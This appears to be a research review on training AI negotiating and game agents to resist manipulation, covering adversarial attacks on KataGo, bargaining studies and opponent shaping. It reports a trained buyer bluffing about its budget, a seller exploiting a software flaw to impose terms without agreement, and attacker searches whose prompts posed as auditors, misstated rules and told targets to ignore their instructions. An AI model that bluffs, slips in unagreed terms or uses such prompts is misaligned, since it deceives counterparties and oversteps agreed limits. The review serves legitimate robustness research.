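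The personas are a fairly mild test of manipulation. Begging and insults change the seller's tone, but the seller still cannot penalise a buyer who refuses, so its threats are empty. All three personas also run on the same model that the buyer trained against. Nobody trained a seller, or searched for one, that could find which tactics still work on this buyer.

### What else the buyer learned

Liu and colleagues publish two negotiations over the cologne, which show how the trained buyer got its better prices. The untrained buyer offered 50, then truthfully told the seller that 56 was its maximum, and paid 56. The trained buyer opened at 10, moved to 25, and then told the seller, "$30? I can go no higher. That's my best offer."

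The buyer could have paid up to 56. In reasoning hidden from the seller, it had just noted that 35 was within its budget, and it described the offer of 30 as a "strong pressure point". In its own reasoning, the seller took 30 to be the buyer's limit, and it accepted. The bluffing buyer earned 0.79, compared with 0 for the honest buyer.

The seller also bluffed, claiming that it couldn't go below 30 when its cost was 23.24. It then turned down 25 and asked for 35. In its reasoning, the buyer took 30 to be the seller's minimum, and it paid 30. So even in an example meant to show the buyer's skill, a false claim may have influenced the price it paid.

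One transcript cannot show how often the buyer bluffs, but a reward based only on the final price reinforces a successful bluff as much as a successful refusal. The buyer may simply have copied its opening line from its standing instructions, which include a sample reply where a shopper says he is tight on budget and offers 10 dollars for a 15-dollar apple. The trained buyer opened by offering 10 dollars for the cologne and saying it was "really tight on budget". Every test used the same instructions, so the results cannot show whether the buyer would open this way without the sample.

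### How an opponent's quirks become part of the task

An agent picks up habits that suit one opponent because of how it is trained. For each product, Liu and colleagues ran eight negotiations and compared each one's reward with the average of the eight. Training then made everything the buyer had written in an above-average negotiation more likely, and everything in a below-average one less likely.

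Suppose one of the eight attempts to buy the cologne ends at 30 dollars, another at 45, and the other six without a deal. The rewards are 0.79, 0.34 and six zeros, for an average of 0.14. Training strongly reinforces the text of the attempt that reached 30. The seller may have given in because the buyer made a good argument, or because the model playing the seller usually gives in on the third exchange whatever the buyer says. The update is the same in both cases, so the buyer is trained to fit a quirk of this seller in the same way as any other feature of the task, such as the budget.

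Designers can close some of these loopholes in advance, as Liu and colleagues did by intercepting sales below the seller's cost. If those sales had counted, each would have earned the buyer the maximum reward, and training would have reinforced whatever wording had confused the seller. The buyer might then have learned to confuse this particular seller rather than to bargain.

That fix works because the designers could state the rule the seller had to obey. They cannot write a similar rule for every tendency, such as how soon the seller stops arguing or how readily it treats a claimed limit as real. The buyer can still exploit these tendencies, and another seller may not share them.

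In Tabacof and Joglekar's study of trained sellers, a flaw in the software during training let a seller accept the buyer's offer, attach new terms, and close the deal on those terms without the buyer's agreement. The untrained sellers attached terms to at most 5% of their acceptances. One aggressively trained seller did so in 56% of its acceptances, even in the tests, where the software ignored the added terms and the trick gained nothing.

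Some dependence on the opponent is unavoidable. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) proves that, in the two negotiation games it studies, no single policy is the best response to every opponent in a one-off encounter. For example, one seller might lower his price only for buyers who plead and another only for buyers who threaten to leave, with each breaking off talks if a buyer tries the other approach. A buyer who doesn't know which seller he faces has no opening that is best against both. Earlier work had found that telling a model to act "cunning" or "desperate" improved its results, but the paper's experiments show that how well such prompts work depends heavily on the opponent.

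The proof concerns getting the best possible terms, so it does not rule out simpler rules that are right against everyone. In an ultimatum game, refusing a share below one's cost is better than accepting it, whoever makes the offer. This may be why the buyer's budget rule held against every new seller and its haggling did not. It also suggests that a learned refusal is most likely to generalise when refusing is the better choice against every opponent. That is not the case once refusal brings punishment, as with Christiano's manipulator.

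### Fixed opponents in board and card games

Results from a different setting are more negative. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on simple games. In the main version, the model played against itself. For comparison, they trained other copies against a fixed expert. In tic-tac-toe, the expert was a program that picks moves by simulating 100 possible continuations. In Kuhn poker, a poker game with a three-card deck, it was a Nash equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit.

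They then tested the models on both games and on four others: Connect Four, a larger poker game called Leduc Hold'em, and two versions of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. A score of 0 is the worst performance observed, and 100 is the best theoretically possible. For the competitive games, the table averages the published scores for moving first and moving second.

| Test game | Trained on tic-tac-toe: self-play | Trained on tic-tac-toe: fixed expert | Trained on Kuhn poker: self-play | Trained on Kuhn poker: fixed expert |
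|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 53.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 0.0 |
| Kuhn poker | 38.8 | 46.0 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Connect Four | 22.8 | 13.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| Leduc Hold'em | 43.0 | 41.5 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 0.0 |

The model that practised tic-tac-toe against the fixed expert became better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play model but worse at four of the five other games. It scored higher at the fifth, Kuhn poker, only because it improved from 3.4 to 28.8 when moving second. When moving first, it scored 63.2, compared with 74.2 for the self-play model.

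Yuan and colleagues conclude that fixed opponents cause overfitting. That fits the tic-tac-toe model's results but explains the Kuhn poker model's less well. An overfitted model should do well against the opponent it trained against, but this one scored below the self-play model even in Kuhn poker, where the test used that same opponent. Its zeros in all the other games look more like a general breakdown, perhaps a failure to produce legal moves, than a strategy that works against only one player.

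The experts may have been poor teachers. In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip, receives a jack, queen or king, and can bet one more chip. Suppose the agent moves first and holds the jack, which always loses if the players compare cards. If it checks, it loses its one chip. If it bluffs by betting, an equilibrium opponent with the king always calls, and the agent loses 2 chips. An opponent with the queen calls a third of the time, so the agent loses 2 chips in those cases and wins 1 otherwise, which averages 0. The opponent is equally likely to hold the king or the queen, so bluffing also loses 1 chip on average.

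Against this expert, then, an agent that always bluffs with the jack earns exactly as much as one that never does, so the reward favours neither habit. Training against a fixed opponent can therefore leave a bad habit uncorrected, even when that opponent plays perfectly. Against an opponent who always calls, the agent that always bluffs would lose 2 chips every time it held the jack.

The comparison is limited as evidence about new opponents because it mostly changes the game. In tic-tac-toe, the test opponents were the program used in training and a stronger version of it that simulates 1,000 continuations, so the better score there is weak evidence of performance against unfamiliar players. Researchers who trained negotiating and game-playing models tend to agree that one opponent is too few. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* warns that a single fixed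 opponent risks teaching opponent-specific strategies, and Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a pool of opponents in *MAGE* because they consider training against one insufficient.

### Sellers who met unfamiliar buyers

Tabacof and Joglekar varied the opponent while keeping the game the same. Their sellers were four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, and the two unfamiliar buyers were GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The sellers' scores run from −0.3 for failing to reach a deal to 1 for the best possible contract. Even the worst contract scores above no deal, so the sellers never faced an offer they would have done better to refuse outright. The study therefore tests how bargaining skill transfers, but not whether agents learn to walk away.

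Training usually helped against the new buyers. With a common learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the network, the average gain over the untrained model ranged from almost nothing for the smallest seller to 0.078 for the largest. With the rate tripled, sellers of all four sizes improved, by 0.037 to 0.089.

The exception was the smallest seller trained at ten times the common rate, which had an unusually large gap between its scores against the two buyers. Each buyer took part in half of the test negotiations, so the gain against each can be calculated from the published averages and gaps. This seller gained about 0.11 against the GPT buyer and lost about 0.01 against Claude. The same model trained at three times the common rate gained about 0.03 against the GPT buyer and 0.05 against Claude. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller only once and tested one buyer from each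 company, so the difference could reflect those two buyer models more than their model families.

The overfitted seller would have looked admirably firm to an observer. When it failed to reach a deal, it typically repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve turns. It closed 88% of its negotiations, down from 94% before training, but on better terms. Tabacof and Joglekar's explanation is that the GPT buyers used in training rewarded this stubbornness by giving way, while Claude did not. An agent trained to resist manipulation could fail in the same way if its refusals worked only because the scripted adversary eventually gave up.

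Other signs of trouble were easier to spot. More than half of this seller's turns began with "I appreciate", and 92% of them contained stray fragments of computer code in the text that the buyer read. Designers often track how far training has moved a model from its starting point, using a statistical distance between the two models' outputs, but this measure would not have singled out the overfitted seller. The largest seller at the tripled rate had moved further (0.437, against 0.313 for the overfitted seller), yet it passed all four of the study's planned behavioural checks, while the overfitted seller failed three.

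What an agent has learned can also fail when its surroundings change, even if each opponent stays the same. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in which software negotiators compete for scarce customers. A policy trained only on isolated two-party negotiations found far fewer matches once it had rivals. A version trained alongside rivals avoided that drop, but it did badly because some of its inputs took different values in the tournament than in training.

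Success against a new opponent can also be misleading if both opponents share a weakness. Tabacof and Joglekar's largest seller, trained at the tripled rate, proposed specific contract terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26% before training. They cite evidence that language models acting as buyers favour the first proposal they receive. A seller that learned to exploit this weakness in one buyer could also exploit it in another, and its transfer ratio would then reflect the buyers' shared weakness. Tabacof and Joglekar cannot tell whether the early proposals caused the gains, and the seller that improved most made such proposals in only 21% of negotiations.

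The same doubt applies to Liu and colleagues' buyer, since its very low opening offers may work on most language models. The problem is worse when the opponents are closely related, as with the three buyer checkpoints in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*. All three came from Liu and colleagues' training run, and one was the buyer that the seller had trained against. Human opponents might react differently from any of these models. Testing a scripted seller that names one price and waits would also help, because it would show how much of a trained seller's score a single fixed habit can achieve. Tabacof and Joglekar mention this comparison but did not run it.

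## What happens when a new adversary is trained against the finished agent?

Agents that have learned to beat one adversary usually lose to a new one trained specifically to beat them. This has happened with simulated robots and with Go programs that play far better than any human. Retraining makes some attacks harder to find, but no defence in these studies has stopped all attacks. The closest experiment in bargaining changed only the agents' instructions, so nobody appears to have run this test on an agent that learned through reward to refuse exploitative offers.

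### Why a search is a harder test than an unfamiliar opponent

An unfamiliar opponent exposes a weakness only by luck. Suppose an agent withstands 99 of 100 possible tactics. An opponent that picks one at random has a 1% chance of hitting the weakness, while one that tries 60 different tactics and keeps the best has a 60% chance. If tactics that nearly work score slightly higher than the rest, the second opponent can build on them and will usually need fewer attempts.

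Unfamiliar behaviour from an opponent can be harmless on its own. Gleave and colleagues studied a game called You Shall Not Pass, in which one simulated humanoid tries to run past another. Opponents that moved at random or lay lifeless won less than 1% of games. An adversary trained against the same runner won 86%, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the experimenters hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games. Training the adversary took less than 3% as many steps as training the runner.

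An adversary that defeats one agent may also be a poor test of another. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests 432 versions of one learned attack, each trained with different settings, against six defended agents. The strongest 5% of attackers against one agent overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. An agent can therefore do well against an adversary that defeated another agent and still have a serious weakness.

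### A search guided only by profit

Wang and colleagues used this kind of search to find the prompts that drew such bad deals from GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker was always GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and the search changed only its instructions. It has five steps:

1. Start with a small pool of instructions for the attacker.
2. Write three variants of each.
3. Let the attacker play several games against the target with each variant, and average its profit.
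4. Keep the four most profitable variants as the new pool.
5. Repeat for five rounds, then choose the most profitable variant in the last pool.

With a pool of four, this procedure tries at most 60 variants. Profit alone decides which variants survive, so nobody has to define manipulation or judge the messages, and a lie is treated the same as a good argument that earns as much.

Wang and colleagues ran the search against six models in four games, and tested each attacker over 20 games before and after the search. The table shows the results for bargaining over the pot of 100, where every deal leaves a total surplus of 40. The last column shows the effect of a defence described below.

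| Target | Attacker's surplus before the search | Attacker's surplus after | Target's surplus after | Target's surplus with written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

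Before the search, the two sides split the surplus almost equally. Afterwards, all six targets lost money on average.

GPT-5.2 lost much more than Kimi-K2, even though the attacker made the least profit against it. GPT-5.2's surplus and the attacker's add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies that they reached a deal in about 13 of the 20 games. GPT-5.2 avoided bad deals more often than the other targets, but the deals it accepted were very bad, with an average loss of about 20. This result is also the least certain, as the 95% interval for the attacker's surplus runs from about 25 to 53.

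The other games show the same pattern:

- In an auction where the item was worth 30 to each bidder and the winner paid its own bid, the attacker averaged a profit of 29.15 against GPT-OSS-120B. It was winning the item for less than 1 on average.
- In a sale where the seller's cost was 40, the attacker bought from the same model for about 20.
- In the last game, two players could fund a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each. GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole cost every time and lost 30.

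The search raised the attacker's average profit in all 24 combinations of game and target, by between 6 and 55.5.

The attackers used deception as well as hard bargaining. Some posed as an auditor or test supervisor and claimed that haggling would count against the target. Others misdescribed the rules, claiming, for example, that the game reversed the two players' shares, so that a tiny share was really a large one. Others invented deadlines, rival suppliers or spending limits. Wang and colleagues report that the attackers did not rely mainly on prompt injection, which means slipping in text that a model mistakes for instructions from its operator. But several of the groups of messages they publish fit that description, including some that tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions. A scripted adversary that only haggles and applies pressure would give an agent no practice against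 these tactics.

### Written rules against a known attacker

Wang and colleagues then tried to protect the targets. They collected the games in which a target had done worst and asked the target model to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules. They added the rules to its instructions and tested it again. Because they did not train the model's weights, the experiment shows what a model can do with written advice but gives little evidence about what it would have learned from reward.

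The rules helped every target. GPT-OSS-120B rose from −25 to 7, and GPT-5.2 from −13.1 to 9.3. Refusing every offer would have brought both to 0, so that alone would account for 25 of GPT-OSS-120B's 32-point gain and 13.1 of GPT-5.2's 22.4-point gain. No target with the rules came close to 20, an equal share of the surplus. The published results also do not show whether these targets still accepted fair offers from an ordinary opponent.

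Each protected model faced the same attacker whose games had supplied the rules. Wang and colleagues mention that they also repeated the search against the protected models, which held up well in most settings but needed further rounds in a minority. They call this evidence preliminary and give no figures. Even a good result would need a check that the agent still accepts fair offers, because no attacker can profit from an agent that refuses everything.

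### The same test on trained networks

Gleave and colleagues ran an early test of retraining the network itself, using robots. Retraining cut the original adversary's win rate to about 10%, but new adversaries then won at least as often as the original had before the retraining. The new adversaries used a different method, lying in the runner's path and tripping it.

Retraining also made the runner worse against normal opponents. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play a normal opponent. When another runner was retrained against both, the normal opponent's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

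These robots were not especially capable, so a stronger agent might have had fewer weaknesses. Go is a better test of that possibility. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It searches possible continuations before each move, and researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

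In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat a KataGo network from 2022. The adversary started by making random moves and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to a stronger one once it was winning often enough. While planning, it could query KataGo's network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

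The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

Repeating the training against the patched program exposed a more serious weakness. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

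The adversary played Go so poorly that it lost even to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

### Three defences in Go

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring of stones.

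In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, to see whether the original design had caused the weakness. The table shows the defended programs' results against the original cyclic adversary and against new ones. Where there were several new adversaries, it gives the highest published win rate.

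| Go program | Original cyclic adversary | New adversary, 512 visits | New adversary, 4,096 visits | New adversary, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 97% at 4,096 visits | – | – | – |
| KataGo December 2023, with cyclic positions | 0% | 91% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, with more such positions | – | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A few per cent | 91% | 59% | 42% |
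| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | – | – | 78% |

All three defended programs beat the original adversary but lost far more often to new ones. More search helped the programs, especially the December 2023 network, but even at 65,536 visits the new adversaries won between 27% and 78% of games.

Most of these adversaries still captured a ring of stones, but varied its size and position, or the stones inside it. A human player would find the differences unimportant, because the player can defend the same way each time, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. KataGo had practised on many such positions and still had not learned a defence that covered the variations. A bargaining agent could fail in the same way if it learned to refuse particular phrases or amounts without learning to compare an offer with its cost.

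One new attack led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then relied on a rule against repeating earlier positions to stop KataGo from taking stones back. The attack did not use a ring, and training on cyclic positions offered no protection against it.

The nine rounds of retraining also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. When both programs used 4,096 visits, the original undefended KataGo beat the retrained version in 66% of games. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength in return for robustness, as designers of a bargaining agent might accept some over-refusal.

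A robust agent should be easier to build for Go than for bargaining, because a Go player has a limited set of legal moves, whereas a bargaining opponent can write anything. But a bargaining agent can walk away and be sure of losing nothing, while a Go program has to keep playing. The Go results therefore do not show that a learned refusal must fail, but they do show that a perfect record against a known adversary is weak evidence that the refusal will hold against a new one.

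### What later work has added

No later Go program appears to have withstood a freshly trained adversary. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines a KataGo-style network with a transformer. According to Tseng and colleagues, this hybrid is more robust to cyclic positions than a conventional network of similar size, but still vulnerable. Outside Go, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that simple retraining failed to protect agents from retrained attackers.

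*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for language models that refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained a model's weights against a learning attacker, then ran established attack searches directly against the finished model. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the method that Wang and colleagues adapted for bargaining, had a success rate of 48.8% against the original model and 10.0% against the trained one. A similar method's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. A third method, which does not have to produce readable text, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%.

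This is the best evidence here that training a language model's weights can protect it from new attacks as well as old ones, though some attacks still succeeded. This result may not carry over to bargaining, because a request for help with a crime is usually harmful whoever makes it, but whether a price of 35 is good depends on the agent's cost.

### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

A defence can be useful without stopping every attack if it makes attacks unprofitable. After their first results, Gleave and colleagues suggested that repeated retraining might protect an agent against a range of adversaries. Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of retraining give this idea some support. With at least 16 visits per move, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, so it was not simply forgetting one defence as it learned the next.

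The later attacks also took more computation to train. The original cyclic adversary took 2,223 days of training on a single graphics processor to reach its 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. The final adversary took 7,337 days, counting the earlier adversaries it built on, and won only 59% of its games. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, describes the new attacks as harder to find than attacks on undefended KataGo.

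However, this depends on how much KataGo can search. At 256 visits, another new adversary won more than 60% of games against the final version after 500 processor-days of training, less than the original adversary needed to beat the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, the same adversary won 4% of games. Retraining may therefore protect an agent less if it has to answer quickly.

The defender also has to find the attacks used in training, which over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation, so that an agent can train against many more of them.

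In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) compared the training effort of attackers and defenders in two small games. They trained an agent against a group of opponents that were also learning, then trained new attackers against the finished agent. In Laser Tag, where players score by hitting each other with a beam, attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to overtake an agent trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to overtake one trained with 80 opponents.

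The agent and each of its 80 opponents trained for 25 million steps, so that protection required two billion extra training steps but added fewer than 15 million to the number an attacker needed. Attackers that kept training still overtook the better-protected agents eventually. Against the self-play agents, the attackers' average results got worse after 20 million steps, probably because their training became unstable. The larger group of opponents therefore delayed the first successful attack but gave no clear advantage against an attacker that kept training.

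In the other game, Simple Push, one player has to work out from the other's movements which of two landmarks is the target. Training with two opponents protected this player about as well as training with 16. Attackers had to train for at least as many steps as the agent had before they did better than its practice opponents. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows, and Simple Push allows only a few.

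The attacks on Simple Push failed until the players could send each other messages. The messages had no effect on the score, so the best policy was to ignore them, but they gave an attacker a way to confuse its victim. Attacks succeeded when there were at least 50 possible messages and failed when there were fewer than 25. A bargaining agent that reads free text faces far more possible messages, and it cannot ignore them all because some contain real offers.

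Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra cost is often justified. A company can limit how often outsiders query its agent, and a modest defence may stop attackers with few resources. In bargaining, the value of a defence also depends on how often an attacker can reuse a successful tactic. The search in *Profit is the Red Team* raised the attacker's profit against GPT-OSS-120B by 44.5 per game. If the search had cost 4,450 in the same units, it would have paid for itself after 100 games. A defence that made the search ten times as expensive would raise the break-even point to 1,000 games. This would deter someone who expects to negotiate once, but not someone who can send the same messages to thousands of copies of a popular model.

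New defences can also create new weaknesses. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a contest in which AI coding agents wrote attacks and defences for robot software over eight generations. In the trial with a simulated humanoid, the attackers began to target the new defence in generations five and six. Each of the two robot platforms had only one run, so this may not be typical. Still, an agent trained to refuse whatever looks like pressure could have a similar weakness, because a rival could imitate pressure to make it turn down a good deal.

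Designers can avoid some of this contest by putting a simple check outside the network. In the bargaining game, a program that blocked any share below 30 would prevent a loss whatever the attacker wrote, just as the rule against early passing stopped KataGo's first adversary. But the attacker could still take nearly all the surplus, and the check works only where designers can specify a bad outcome in advance. The agent also learns nothing from the check that it could use in a game without one.

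## Do varied or learning opponents teach a broader lesson?

Training against varied or learning opponents can help an agent against unfamiliar ones, but it does not reliably make the agent harder to manipulate. In one experiment, an agent trained against a wide range of fixed strategies learned to adapt quickly to each opponent, and a second learning agent used that adaptability to extort it. The best positive evidence comes from language models that learned to refuse harmful requests by training against an attacker that was also learning.

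### Four replacements for a single script

| Method | What happens in training | What decides the tactics the agent meets |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing in random opponents | In a fixed share of episodes, an opponent that acts at random replaces the usual one | Chance |
| Rotating through a pool | Each episode draws an opponent from a set of policies | The designers' choice of pool |
| Self-play | The agent plays a copy of itself, or a partner that trains in the same way | How the agent itself currently plays |
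| Co-trained adversary | An attacker earns reward when the agent fails, and both keep learning | The attacker's search for what works |

Designers can combine these methods, as Czempin and Gleave did when they trained an agent against a group of opponents that were also learning.

### Random opponents

The easiest change is to mix in random opponents. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) tries this in a game on a ten-by-ten grid. Two agents paint the tiles they stand on and can lock a tile so the other cannot take it back. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. The agents have separate networks and train against each other, which Singh counts as self-play.

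After 8,000 episodes of training against each other, one of the two agents won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000 episodes it won only 21.6%, although a random player would have won half. The two agents still won about equally often against each other, so their training results did not show the decline. Singh's explanation is that each had specialised in countering the other and had become worse at playing anyone else.

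Singh then replaced that agent's opponent with a random player in 20% of episodes. Over ten training runs, the agent's average win rate against a random player after 12,000 episodes was 77.1%, with individual runs between 55.7% and 93.9%. The 21.6% figure without mixing comes from a single run.

The test used the same random player as the training. The agent had met it about 2,400 times by then, so the result shows the agent kept a skill it was still practising. Singh did not test the agent against a third kind of opponent. Mixing in random opponents was also not enough by itself, since the win rate fell to 12.6% in a run that kept them but left out a standard rescaling of the network's inputs.

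A random opponent would hardly ever produce a convincing lie, but it could still help train a bargaining agent. If it chose its messages and offers independently, the phrase "final offer" would sometimes accompany a good price. An agent that had learned to refuse any offer containing that phrase would then lose reward, so training would favour judging offers by their price instead.

### Rotating teammates

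LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, rotate teammates rather than opponents. IPPO, or independent proximal policy optimisation, is a common method in which each agent trains its own network and treats the others as part of the environment. In their game, two drones chase moving targets and two observers help the drones see them. With rotation, each of the four agents has three policies that learn by different algorithms, and uses one of them in each episode.

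For the test, LeRoy and Kolb replaced one team member in each episode with a policy trained by another algorithm. Agents trained with rotation averaged a reward of 174.52, compared with 129.38 for agents trained by ordinary IPPO. LeRoy and Kolb do not consider the difference statistically significant, because rewards varied between episodes with standard deviations of 180 and 154. They conclude that ordinary training had already taught the agents the game rather than the habits of particular teammates.

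In their support, the ordinary agents did as well with the newcomer as with their usual teammates, with whom they had averaged 125.06. But the lack of a significant difference does not show that rotation adds nothing. With this much variation, a gap of 45 would be significant at the usual 5% level if each average came from about 106 episodes or more. The test was also fairly easy, since only one team member was new and its algorithm is closely related to one in the rotation pool.

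Even in ordinary training, each agent's teammates were also learning, so it had to cope with partners that kept changing. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that this kept the agents from settling on an "arbitrary handshake", a convention that works only with a partner who shares it. A scripted adversary never changes, so their result gives no reason to expect training against one script to generalise as well.

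Cooperation may also carry over to unfamiliar agents more easily than resistance to manipulation does. A new teammate earns reward from catching the same targets, so two agents that both play sensibly will often work well together. But a manipulator earns more by finding whatever the agent handles badly, and can then exploit that weakness repeatedly.

### Why self-play avoids a partner's weaknesses

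When one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play pushes each copy to find the other's weaknesses. But in bargaining, both sides lose if they fail to reach a deal. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that when players share a reward, exposing a partner's weakness hurts both of them. Agents trained by self-play then learn to avoid exposing weaknesses, so the weaknesses remain.

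Their example comes from Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. A pair trained by self-play earned a reward of 240, but one agent relied on the players always moving clockwise around each other. With a partner that went the other way, the reward fell to 4.6.

An adversary that earns reward by lowering the agent's score creates a new problem, which Lauffer and colleagues call self-sabotage. In Overcooked, some agents trained with this kind of objective stood in front of the plates so that nobody could serve a dish. In bargaining, such an adversary could refuse every deal. The agent would then learn nothing about manipulation, because no reply could improve its result.

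Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one partner it might have. Walking anticlockwise qualifies, because it works well with a partner who does the same. Blocking the plates does not. To enforce the rule, they give the adversary a practice partner, which they call a manipulator, and repeat four steps:

1. A copy of the adversary practises with the manipulator for a few updates, learning to maximise its own reward.
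2. The updated copy plays with the agent that the designers want to strengthen.
3. The manipulator changes its behaviour so that the same practice would produce a copy that leaves the agent with a lower score.
4. The real adversary takes one learning step with the changed manipulator.

The adversary learns only to play well with a partner. The harm comes from the choice of partner, because the manipulator searches for a sensible way of playing that the agent cannot handle. Meanwhile, the agent learns to cope by training with the adversary. The designers discard the manipulator at the end.

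Lauffer and colleagues tested the trained agents against newly trained adversaries in a game where two players earn reward by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other. An agent trained by self-play earned 0.98 in training but only 0.16 against the most damaging adversary that obeyed the rule. An agent trained with one version of the new method earned 0.93 in training and at least 0.84 against both kinds of attack that obeyed the rule. An agent trained with another version earned 0.98 in training but only 0.25 under attack, so the method does not always make an agent robust. The game also has only two colours to choose from, which allows far fewer ways to attack than a conversation does.

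The rule allows threats. Christiano's manipulator, who demands 100 and punishes refusal, never has to punish a target that always pays, so his policy can count as a best response to that target. But an adversary that practised only with such a target would never encounter a refusal, so it would get no reward for learning to punish one. A designer who wanted the agent to face extortion would probably have to add extortion separately.

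### Opponent shaping as a model of manipulation

The manipulator's method is called opponent shaping, in which one learner acts to change what another learns. A naive learner treats its opponent as fixed, whereas a shaper accounts for how the opponent will behave after learning from the shaper's actions. Shaping can be harmless, as when a player repays cooperation so that others learn to cooperate. It can also serve as a model of manipulation, because the shaper can lead its target step by step into choices that leave the target worse off.

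In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network that decides how an agent should change its policy after each match. They rewarded the network for the agent's results over 100 matches, against opponents that included naive learners and copies of itself. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent using this network and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in 16.4%.

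Over the 50 matches, the naive learner averaged 0.90 a round, slightly less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting. A victim of Press and Dyson's fixed extorter, by contrast, earns more by complying than by defecting. Shaping can leave a naive learner worse off than such a victim because the learner adjusts to the shaper's latest policy without accounting for where the changes are leading.

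Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with the shaper's final policy fixed from the start. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, because its earlier cooperation had come from the sequence of changes in the shaper's policy. Designers who script a manipulator's final behaviour could therefore leave out the changes that made the manipulation work.

When the shaper played a copy of itself, however, the two cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. An agent's good behaviour towards copies of itself is therefore poor evidence that it will not manipulate a weaker learner.

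### What a mixed pool did to extortion

Weis and colleagues show how practice with varied opponents can make an agent easy to extort. They trained an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against fixed strategies drawn at random. Each strategy set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent did not know which strategy it faced, so it learned to identify the strategy during the game and switch to the best response.

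This was the frozen agent, described earlier, that a newly trained one learned to extort. Weis and colleagues used payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 and −1 when only one player defected. The extorter earned about 1.25 a round with one training method and about 0.9 with another. With the first method, the victim could have earned at most 0.5, because in each round where the extorter gains a point over mutual cooperation, the victim loses two.

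A random pool would rarely include extortion strategies, since their probabilities have to fit a particular formula. Adding more of them would not have taught the agent to refuse, because the best response to a fixed extorter is to comply. An agent trained against a pool of scripts learns to refuse only if refusing earns more reward against those scripts than complying does, however many there are.

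In the main experiment, each agent played half its games against random fixed strategies and half against another learning agent, and the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. The agents ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, and also when they kept the mix of opponents but told each agent whom it was facing.

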